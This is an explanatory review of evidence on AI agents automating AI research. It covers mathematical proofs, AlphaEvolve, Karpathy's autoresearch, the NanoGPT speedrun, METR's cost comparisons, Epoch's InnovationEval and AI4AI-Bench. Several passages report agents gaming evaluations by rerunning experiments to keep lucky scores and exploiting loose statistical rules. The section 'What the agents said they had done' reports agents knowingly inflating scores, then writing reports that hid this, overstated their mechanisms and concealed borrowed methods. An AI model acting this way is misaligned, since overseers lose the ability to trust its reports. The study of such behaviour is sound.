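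The mathematical record behind the argument is strong, and it has grown since Patel wrote on 13 November. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted about three famous problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that a fluid can break down even when nothing pushes it, a stronger result than OpenAI's. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), others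 have since verified the proof independently. Nobody has yet written a full explanation for human readers.

AI research has few equivalents of the Riemann hypothesis. Much of it consists of modest improvements, so OpenAI's October release may be a better comparison. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted results on 372 problems, about one in 11 of those OpenAI had posed, and 63% of the 372 were fully solved. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the average result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failures cost about as much as successes, the total cost per problem with a result was roughly $1,000 to $11,000, which a company would happily pay for a better training method.

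Patel concedes that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, over developing new theories. This overstates the role of counterexamples, which make up only 21% of the results that Leech and colleagues counted. Most of the others are general proofs.

### Ord's objection

The point about new theories comes from *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, an August 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that proof is only one part of mathematics and not the most important one. A single line of a journal page can express more statements than the observable universe has particles, so even a machine that proved each one in a microsecond would almost never get to one worth proving. Good mathematicians find the interesting questions without going through the dull ones. Nobody has a good benchmark for that skill, so nobody has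 a good reward for training a model in it. Ord says there is "very little evidence either way" on whether current systems have it.

Ord also tries to quantify the value of a question. If a theorem takes 500 bits to write down, the yes-or-no question behind it already contains 499 of them, and the answer adds one. This illustrates the point neatly, but bits are a poor measure of effort, since the answer to the Riemann hypothesis is also a single bit and took 17 million lines to establish.

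The proofs published since August don't answer Ord, because people had posed the famous questions long before. Some mathematicians expect AI to take over more than proving. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes, without trying to demonstrate it, that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics, which would presumably include asking questions.

Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so a lot must be possible without that ability. In AI research, people have also already posed the main question, which is how to train a better model for less.

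That reply works for goals, but it works less well for hypotheses, which are what Ord compares good mathematical questions to. A team that wants cheaper training still has to decide which ideas to try. Twenty yes-or-no choices in a training recipe give 1,048,576 combinations. A large company could try them all at a dollar per test, but at $10,000 per test that would cost over $10 billion, so somebody would need the research judgement to skip nearly all of them. How much Ord's objection matters for AI research therefore depends a lot on what a test costs.

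### Could a search have found the transformer?

Patel's main example is the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Older recurrent networks process text one word at a time. A transformer uses a calculation called attention to pass information directly between words, so a chip can process the whole text at once during training. Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers already knew what attention was good for.

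The dates only partly support this. Researchers added attention to a recurrent network for translation in 2014. But in mid-2015, two years before the transformer, two of its other parts didn't exist in their later form. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and make deep networks much easier to train, appeared in December 2015. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, appeared in July 2016. An AI system in mid-2015 would also have had to invent these or find substitutes. By late 2016 it would have had all the main parts, and combining them is the kind of work Patel describes. So the example is better evidence for saving several months than two years.

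A search that scored translations and measured training time would probably have picked out the transformer. Dubach argues in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that the transformer won because it ran well in parallel on graphics chips, not because its theory was more elegant. The smaller version in the original paper trained in 12 hours on eight such chips and beat earlier systems on a standard translation test.

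The harder problem is that the story relies on hindsight. In 2015 there were many ways to improve a recurrent network, and removing the recurrence was only one of them. The story leaves out the other combinations that a search would have tried first. A fairer test would give a model only what researchers knew at the time and count how many candidates it trained before it reached something like the transformer.

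### A general model or a specialist?

The mathematical results came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's general models, not from systems that could only do mathematics. A company could likewise give its best general model a scaffold suited to AI research. Or it could train a specialist with reinforcement learning on thousands of research problems, though the specialist might be poor at everything else. This training would be expensive, because each attempt at a problem means training a model. The specialist would also learn to exploit any flaws in the evaluators that scored its attempts.

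Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks skill in AI research alone would be enough to start the loop. Patel calls even GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace a video editor. But a narrow system can still find general methods. Google's researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple coding problems. On this view, a system that specializes in AI research could find a training method that makes models better at law without knowing any law itself.

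That seems right about methods, but for the loop to start, the specialist's discoveries would have to make its successor better at research, which takes many skills. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said that weak judgement and poor self-checking still hold models back. Even a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. A specialist with the same weaknesses would need people to make up for them, and the loop could then run no faster than those people worked. To avoid this, the specialist would need to be good at nearly every step from choosing an experiment to deciding whether to believe the result, though not at unrelated tasks such as editing video.

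### The best of a hundred identical runs

A result is much easier to trust in mathematics than in model training. If 10,000 agents look for a proof and one finds an argument that the proof checker Lean accepts, the 9,999 failures don't cast doubt on it. In training, the failures matter because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Two runs of the same recipe therefore produce slightly different models, and one of many attempts can score well by chance.

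Suppose a team trains the same small model again and again, and its scores on some test average 70% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* runs will on average score

70 + 0.5 · *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Identical runs | *m*(*n*) | Average best score | False gain |
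|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% | none |
| 10 | 1.54 | 70.8% | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 71.3% | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 71.6% | 1.6 points |

Trying 100 useless ideas once each would produce the same false gain of 1.3 points. Some agents have inflated their scores by rerunning experiments and keeping the best result.

Noise also hides real improvements. Suppose one of the 100 ideas truly adds half a point and the other 99 do nothing. After one run of each, the good idea comes first only about 8% of the time. Averaging *k* runs divides the noise by the square root of *k*, so with 16 runs per idea the noise falls to an eighth of a point and the good idea comes first about 91% of the time, but that takes 1,600 runs. The team could save money by rerunning only the top ten from the first round, for 260 runs in all, but the good idea makes the top ten less than 40% of the time.

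### Small tests for large models

A test that takes seconds is easy to repeat 16 times. A million chip-hours is enough for 60 million one-minute kernel tests on single chips, 10,000 training runs of 100 chip-hours each, or one run that uses the full million. Dubach puts the cost of a major training run for OpenAI's Orion model at $500 million or more. If a company tested ideas only at that scale, and about one in 11 worked, as in the October mathematics release, each success would cost over $5 billion on average.

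Researchers test ideas on small models and hope that the gains carry over, but there is often a good reason why they might not. For example, a better way to set the starting parameters might save the first 1,000 steps of training. That is 10% of a 10,000-step test run but only 0.1% of a full run of a million steps, which is too little to notice.

Small tests can also reject methods that would have helped. Suppose a new method has a 5% higher error than the old one in the small test, but its error falls slightly faster with more computing power, in proportion to computing power raised to −0.11 instead of −0.10. The two methods have equal error at about 130 times the computing power of the test. At 10,000 times, the new method's error is 4% lower, but a search that keeps only the winners of the small test would already have discarded it.

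The usual remedy is to test an idea at several sizes and extrapolate the trend. If each model takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, the largest test uses more than all the others combined. Only a few ideas can be tested at that size, and choosing them again takes research judgement.

Human researchers have the same problems with noise, cost and scale, and AI has improved quickly anyway, so these problems don't show that agents can't do AI research. Agents might even repeat experiments properly more often than people do. But the problems make it risky to predict the pace of AI research from the pace of mathematics, especially if computing power is scarce.

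### Choosing what to measure

The score may also not measure the right thing. Cindy Wu, in a criticism Patel responds to, says that most of the work of building general AI is defining a measure that a search can't game. Patel answers that pre-training already has one, the error on held-out text. Patel also suggests tests that would suit any kind of AI, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has only seen texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. These are much harder to game than most benchmarks. But a search over training methods would have to train a new model before each test, and most small models would fail the relativity test however good the training method was.

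Held-out error is far more practical, but it is an average. Suppose difficult reasoning, which the company most wants to improve, makes up 1% of the held-out text, and the error per word is about the same everywhere. If a new method reduces the error on the reasoning passages by 10% but raises it by 0.2% on the rest, the average error rises by about 0.1% and the evaluator rejects the method. The company could give the reasoning passages more weight, but then somebody has to decide which passages matter, and how much, before the search starts.

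In the same discussion with Patel and Schulman, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario in which this never fully works. AI would become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark, but a gap between benchmark performance and real use would remain. Millidge thinks this scenario is unlikely, because training on specific tasks already carries over to other tasks to some extent.

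## Have AI agents made AI models cheaper to train or run?

Yes, but companies report only small savings on their largest systems. In the clearest case, an algorithm from Google's AlphaEvolve cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%. Agents have found far larger speed-ups on small test problems, including one of 52 times, but these can't be extrapolated to the cost of a leading model. In nearly all of these cases, people set the goal and the scoring method before the search began.

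### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Training Gemini involves multiplying matrices that are too large for a chip's fastest memory, so a kernel cuts them into tiles and works on a few at a time. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and Google's engineers had written rules for choosing it. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for better rules, scoring each candidate by how long the kernel took on matrix shapes from real use. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the new rules made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

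A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 81% of the original time, a saving of 19%. If that shortened total training time by 1%, Amdahl's law implies that the kernel originally took about 5% of training time. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%.

A 1% saving on a $500 million training run, which is Dubach's figure for OpenAI's Orion, would still be worth $5 million. But halving the cost of training would take 69 successive 1% savings, and most of them would have to come from other parts of the process. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this was a case of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors, though by too little to make AlphaEvolve's next search noticeably better.

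The second use was in Google's data centres, where a scheduler decides which machine should run each job, another version of bin packing. A machine whose memory is full can't accept more work, even if its processors are half idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short scoring function that matches jobs to machines, and Google DeepMind reported that the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources that would otherwise sit idle. Novikov and colleagues first tested it in a simulator on records of past workloads, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. The saving isn't specific to AI, since the same machines also run Google's other services.

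The third use was chip design. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was using the system regularly on the next generation of TPUs and had built one of its circuit designs into the silicon. The announcement gives no figure for the speed or energy saved. According to the same announcement, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, a job that had previously taken people months, saving engineers' time as well as computing power.

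Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Some early customers gained much more than Google did. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, made its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster to train and run. These figures come from Google's marketing, but they are plausible because Google's specialists had already spent years tuning the code for training Gemini, and Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement.

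*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's own system for writing kernels and reports speed-ups of between 1.2 and 17 times on code that the company uses in production, such as the models that choose which advertisements to show. Those speed-ups are relative to PyTorch, a general-purpose library that has to work for every kind of model. The system was only "competitive" with kernels that experts had written by hand. Its main advantage over the experts was that it took hours instead of weeks, so Meta can now get specialized kernels for operations that would never have justified an expert's time. It can also write kernels for Meta's own chips, even though those chips hardly appear in the text that language models learn from.

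### A 52-fold speed-up on a small test

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model some code that trains a small language model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The agent rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the results for May 2025 and April 2026, and Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, adds two from in between:

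| Model | Date | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast.

Anthropic warns against reading the 50-fold speed-up as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It therefore doesn't show that Anthropic can now train its models for a fiftieth of the price. Starting code that uses 1% of what the processor can do could be made up to 100 times faster without changing the calculation. If a company's training code already gets 40% of the theoretical maximum out of its chips, the same kind of work can make it at most 2.5 times faster, however good the agent is.

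The test also runs on an ordinary processor, not on AI chips. Much of the difficulty of a large training run is in moving data between thousands of chips and recovering when one fails, and the test includes neither problem. Google's kernel better shows what agents can do with code that experts have already tuned. The gain there was 23% on one component and 1% overall.

The comparison between models is much more informative than the one with people, because the models all started from the same code. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9 to 52 times in eleven months, so they became far better at this kind of optimization. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because it stops after eight hours, and somebody with a month would presumably reach a speed-up of well over four times.

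### Karpathy's autoresearch

In Anthropic's test, the same training must be done in less time. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, let an agent change the training itself. His system, autoresearch, consists of a 630-line program that trains a small language model, an agent that may edit the program, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Each experiment is scored by the model's error on text it was not trained on. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

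The gains therefore held in a larger model, although that model was still small and leading models are many times larger. Karpathy expects every leading company to work this way, with swarms of agents tuning small models and trying the most promising changes on larger ones. He calls the remaining work "just engineering", but admits it is a lot more complex at scale.

Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of techniques that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to search automatically for good architectures and settings. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet. I think both sides have a point.

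An AutoML system could have found many changes of this kind if someone had listed the options in advance, but an agent doesn't need such a list.

Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to automate AI research, used the same set-up for one of three tests of its own system. The baseline was stronger this time, because dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had by then improved Karpathy's program together. The test measures bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of held-out text, and lower is better. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an improvement from 0.9372 to 0.9109. To match Karpathy's original overnight result, the community's best program needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's.

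Recursive checked its own results fairly carefully. Before the comparison, it removed some minor reward hacks from the community's program and averaged that program's score over ten random seeds. It also published the results for others to inspect. In a second experiment, the system started from a plain transformer and still overtook the community's best. Recursive concedes that the system may not have rediscovered the techniques independently, since the underlying models may already have been trained on many of them.

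### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of people and agents working on the same problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed error on held-out text as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, and everyone trains it on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to a review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 and making it 31 times faster.

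Four of those records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent sped up a kernel's use of memory, and another noticed that the compiled program was ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR couldn't tell how much the people had guided the agents, how many attempts had failed or how much computing power they used.

Recursive entered the competition in June 2026 and lowered the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. In a July press release about a $410 million deal with Recursive, Amazon described this as beating "a two-year human leaderboard record". That description is generous, because the improvement was only 2.8% and agents had already helped to write the program. The direct saving is also tiny. At $3 per chip-hour, a training run costs about 50 cents, and the new record cuts that by less than two cents. The competition matters only if its methods also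 work on larger models, as some have. Muon, an optimiser that a human contributor introduced in the third record, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

A separate track of the competition fixes the architecture and data, lets contestants change the optimiser and related settings, and counts training steps instead of seconds. The AI company Prime Intellect has run two large experiments on this track. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first, in which two agents from OpenAI and Anthropic spent two weeks on about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and the agents drew heavily on methods that people were publishing while the experiment ran.

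In its second experiment, in August 2026, Prime Intellect ran 18 models, this time without internet access. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days on eight chips, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Claude Opus 5 was second, closing 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

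The evaluator was unusually strict. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times from random seeds that it couldn't change, and the average error had to beat the target by a margin that luck would produce only about once in a thousand attempts. Earlier agents had abused looser rules, for example by exploiting the number of samples in the statistical test. Better models also handled noise better. They repeated borderline experiments, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the program, and removed changes that had stopped helping. Weaker models often dropped a good idea after a single run, or because of a bug in their own code.

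Training in fewer steps can cost as much if each step is slower. Fable 5's program needs 17% fewer steps than the baseline, but training would take just as long if its more elaborate optimiser made each step take 21% longer. The track has no time limit, so agents have no reason to avoid slow steps.

Agents have scored much lower in other tests on the speedrun. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found in 2025 that agents struggled to reproduce improvements people had already made, even with hints. In the later NanoGPT-Bench, agents had 2.7 days to match five months of human progress. They recovered 9.3% of it, mostly by tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step), according to a summary on the link-sharing site backlist. Differences in tasks and time limits may partly explain the gap between this result and 82%, and the spread in Prime Intellect's results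 suggests that the choice of model alone can make a very large difference.

### What the same money buys from people

It is unclear from these records whether the agents were worth their cost. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a way to measure this called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only on budgets below that level.

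METR interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors and estimated that making the program 1% faster takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then finds no more. With any budget between $500 and $2,500, the agent achieves more than a person would. The agent's expenditure horizon is therefore $2,500, the budget above which a person would achieve more.

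METR then ran six agents starting from the March 2026 record, spending around $10,000 on each. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because the agents had only been picking lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thought the competition's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes from the best models.

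A horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of 1.2%, or about one second of training time. By the same estimate, Recursive's 2.8% improvement would have cost about $7,000 in human labour. So as of July, agents working alone on this problem had done what a good engineer could do in a week or less.

METR's test may understate what agents can do. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, and METR says its scaffold probably wasted many of them, though it doubts that wasting fewer would raise the maximum speed-up much. The human estimate rests on two interviews and a language model's guesses about how long past contributions took. The newest model in the test was also older than Fable 5, which did ten times as well as GPT-5.5 in Prime Intellect's experiment. METR measured only agents working alone, and a person who uses an agent for the tedious parts may achieve far more than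 either would separately.

### Searching for architectures, data and training algorithms

The speedrun confines agents to one small program. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied evolutionary search to three larger parts of AI development. Its system adds to the usual loop by starting with a library of notes from human research, including about 150 entries from 100 papers for the architecture task, and by using a language model to condense the logs after each experiment into lessons for later rounds.

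The first task was to design a form of attention that uses less compute. In a standard transformer, the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as much. Linear attention needs only ten times as much, but models that use it tend to be less capable. The system produced 1,350 designs, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet, a strong human design. The best scored 0.97 points higher on average, nearly three times the gain from a recent human improvement.

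Picking the best of 1,350 designs also favours designs that scored well by luck. If all 1,350 models were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of half a point, as in the earlier example of identical runs, the best would score about 1.7 points above the average. How much of the 0.97 points is real therefore depends on how noisy the benchmark scores were and how many times the winner was retrained.

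For the second task, the system wrote programs to clean pre-training data. Models trained on the cleaned data scored 3.96 points higher on average than models trained on the original data, and over 18 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Any careful cleaning might have produced some of this gain.

The third task was to improve on GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Models trained with the new algorithms scored up to 11.67 points higher on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and up to 5.04 points higher on the larger OlympiadBench. The AIME has only 30 problems, so 11.67 points amount to three or four more correct answers.

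These are gains in quality at a given cost, and they would produce savings if a company could reach the old quality with less training. Estimating those savings requires measuring how much more computing power the old method needs to match the new one. That is also the comparison that matters for leading models, and it is expensive at their scale.

Researchers largely no longer need to code each experiment in searches like this. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation (Yang, 2026), presents an automated executor, a system that takes a research idea in words, writes the code and runs the experiment. It ran over 90% of the pre-training ideas that language models proposed. But finding a good idea is much harder than running one, and Karpathy's agent kept fewer than 3% of the changes it tried. An executor saves researchers from coding the rejected changes, but testing each one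 still uses chip time.

Agents were also still well behind people at post-training in April 2026. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small open model and has to train it to do well on a particular benchmark. Clark reports that the best agents scored 25–28%, while the versions post-trained by the developers' own researchers scored 51%.

### Engineering, tuning and new methods

The gains fall into three groups, which differ in how easily they carry over to a leading model. Engineering makes the same calculation run faster. Tuning adjusts the settings of known methods or combines those methods better. A new method changes how a model learns or computes in a way nobody had tried before.

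| Result | Kind of gain | Size | Where it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel rules | engineering | 1% less training time | Gemini |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduler | engineering | 0.7% of computing recovered | Google's data centres |
| KernelEvolve | engineering | 1.2 to 17 times, per workload | Meta's production systems |
| Anthropic's test | engineering | 52 times | a small model on an ordinary processor |
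| Autoresearch | mostly tuning | 11% faster | a small model, then a larger one |
| Fable 5 on the speedrun | mostly tuning | 17% fewer steps | a 124-million-parameter model |
| ASI-Evolve's attention | possibly new methods | 0.97 points | research models |

Only engineering has produced savings that companies have measured in their largest systems, partly because a company can use a faster kernel in its next training run without worrying that it will make the model worse. The savings from engineering also have the firmest limit, because no kernel can run faster than the chip allows.

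Tuning has no such ceiling, but the best settings for a small model are often wrong for a large one, so somebody has to find them again at each size. New methods can be worth the most, since one good optimiser may help every later model, but they are also the area with the least evidence that agents can help. In one part of its first experiment, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. In its second experiment, the winning programs all used components similar to published ones.

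People also rely mostly on existing ideas in the speedrun. METR analysed a 31-fold speed-up and found that techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and original ideas a factor of only 1.6. METR classed none of the four AI-assisted records as original, but it classed only a third of all records since January 2025 as original, so four picked at random from that period would include no original idea about one time in five.

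## Can AI agents invent new training methods on their own?

In published tests, AI agents have hardly ever invented new training methods on their own. Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a post-training method, and neither got close to one that human researchers had published earlier in the year. Yet Anthropic's agents beat two human researchers by a wide margin on an open problem in AI safety. Much of the difference between these results comes from what people had decided before the agents started.

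### A paper the models hadn't seen

A new training method is hard to grade because a model trained on the machine learning literature can return an existing method under a new name. Owen and Bye describe InnovationEval, a test Epoch designed to avoid this. Epoch took a paper too new to be in the models' training data, gave agents without internet access the same kind of problem, and compared their results with the paper's.

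The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a change to the reinforcement learning that companies use in post-training. In GRPO, the usual algorithm, the model answers each question several times. Each answer gets a reward, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the training signal for that answer is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight programs and two pass their tests. The average reward is 0.25, so every token in the two good programs gets +0.75 and every token in the six bad ones gets −0.25. Even if a single wrong character broke a long program, training makes the rest of that program less likely too. If all eight programs fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

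Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the fact that a model can often find its own mistake once the error message is in front of it. SDPO adds the feedback to the prompt and has the same model score its original answer again, token by token. The signal for each token is

log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Most tokens are about as likely as they were before the feedback, so their signals are close to zero. The signal is strongly negative only around the mistake. For example, if the feedback cut the probability of the "+ 1" that caused the mistake from 0.9 to 0.1, that token's signal would be about −2.2. Where the only feedback is right or wrong, a successful answer to the same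 question can replace the error message.

On a benchmark of programming problems, SDPO raised a small model's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO adds little training time because scoring an existing answer is much faster than writing a new one.

SDPO mostly combines known parts. Researchers already used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's probabilities, and they knew that models can use feedback in a prompt. The new step was to make the model its own teacher. If Patel is right that AI is unusually good at connecting closely related ideas, agents should find inventions like this first.

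Neither of the two AI agents tested invented a new training method on its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made a real improvement, apparently by copying methods it already knew, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made none. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But it also made training much slower, so it has to be compared with what the old method would reach in the same time. The figure was 15% on that comparison, which also left out gains that broke the spirit of the task. SDPO gained 7.6 points on the programming benchmark, and 15% of that would be about one point.

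### What the agents said they had done

Both agents wrote reports that implied success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models knew the higher scores would be false and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 noted that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence.

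The reports also described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely mentioned the earlier work the agents had drawn on. These problems take more work to catch than the inflated scores. A company can catch a lucky run by retraining the final program with new random seeds, as METR did in its speedrun test, but someone who knows the literature has to read the code to catch a false claim of novelty. If every result needs that much checking, agents save researchers far less time than their output suggests.

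### Falling short with the answer in hand

Between building the test and publishing it, Epoch got access to newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Runs with these models showed whether they could make the method work, but no longer measured whether they could invent it.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its report, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with bad results. In another experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these runs matched the published result.

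Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks, which seems right. If an agent can't match the paper's results even when given the paper, then a lack of inventiveness doesn't explain all of the 65% to 85% that Sol missed. Published methods can also depend on details that the text leaves out, so a human trying to reproduce SDPO from scratch might have trouble too.

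The comparison is also tough on the agents because Epoch chose a paper that worked. Eleven researchers wrote it, and many equally capable teams must have spent similar effort on ideas that failed. It would be fairer to compare the agents with a human team given the same 3,000 hours of chip time and no hint of the answer. InnovationEval is therefore good evidence that an agent couldn't reliably replace a successful research team in the summer of 2026, but one paper and a handful of runs aren't enough to measure how far it was behind the average team.

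### Tuning the run instead of the algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more systems on more problems, with much less time for each. It used ten research repositories, each containing code for a different kind of training algorithm and a starting model. The tasks ranged from fine-tuning a small coding model to making an image generator's pictures more attractive, and two involved no training.

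An agent gets four hours on one chip to improve the repository's algorithm, with unlimited use of a quick approximate test. Chi and colleagues keep only the agent's code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with a hidden evaluator. They run the original code under the same conditions, so any difference in score comes from the agent's changes.

To average results as different as image quality and exam accuracy, they put every task on one scale. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect model scores 1. If *b* is the original's result and *m* the best possible one, an agent that reaches a better result *x* scores

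0.1 + 0.9 · (*x* − *b*) / (*m* − *b*)

The image generator started with a rating of 5.84, and the highest possible rating was 23.23. One agent raised it to 17.7, closing 68% of the gap, for a score of 0.71.

Few results were that good. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 of them scored below 0.1, meaning the agent left the code worse than it found it or produced no usable model. Claude Opus 5 did best with an average of 0.250, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 0.174. Opus 5's average falls to about 0.205 without one task, in which three of its five attempts got a perfect score. On fine-tuning the coding model, only two of the 29 system configurations beat the original code, and the better one raised the share of problems solved from 12.7% to 13.8%.

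Chi and colleagues used a language model to classify the changes agents made in each submission. Of the 263 submissions whose changes it could classify, 141 changed only how long the run trained, which checkpoint it kept, or settings such as the learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for instance through a new training objective or a different update rule. Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141.

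The stronger systems changed the learning algorithm more often, so some of the gap in scores reflects which system made the change. Telling an agent to work on the learning algorithm therefore might not raise its score. Letting the same models reason for longer did raise scores, and it also led them to change the learning algorithm more often. From the lowest effort setting to the highest, the share of submissions that did so rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

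Chi and colleagues care about this distinction because better learning rules also help to train the next agent, creating a feedback loop. They argue that faster kernels and better data both have limits, so most of any compounding improvement would have to come from better learning rules. Anthropic puts much less weight on invention. It argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that progress in between consists mainly of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well.

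### The agents that did change the algorithm

The perfect scores came from a task that involved training a model to solve board puzzles. The repository's code trained the model with GRPO, and the model solved 17% of new puzzles. The successful agents dropped reinforcement learning. They generated many boards, used a solver to find the best move at every step, and trained the model to copy those moves.

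This was smart, and a human researcher in a hurry might well have missed it. But learning from correct examples is one of the oldest training methods, and it was available here only because a program could compute the right answers. Companies use reinforcement learning largely for problems where they can't do that. The 122 submissions are better read as an upper limit on attempts at invention, because they include any agent that changed the training data or borrowed a known objective.

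Another task was to prune a language model, which means removing parameters to make it smaller without damaging it too much. The original code removed parameters once and stopped, leaving the model with a perplexity of 53.4. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and 1 would be perfect. One agent added two rounds of training in which the pruned model learned from the full one, and got the perplexity down to about 13. Its first attempt scored 572, which the agent traced to a bug that made the pruning step for the first layer read data from the last layer.

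In a third task, the original code averaged the parameters of 72 image models, giving each model the same weight. One agent rebuilt the test so that scoring a set of weights took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used it to compare five ways of choosing the weights.

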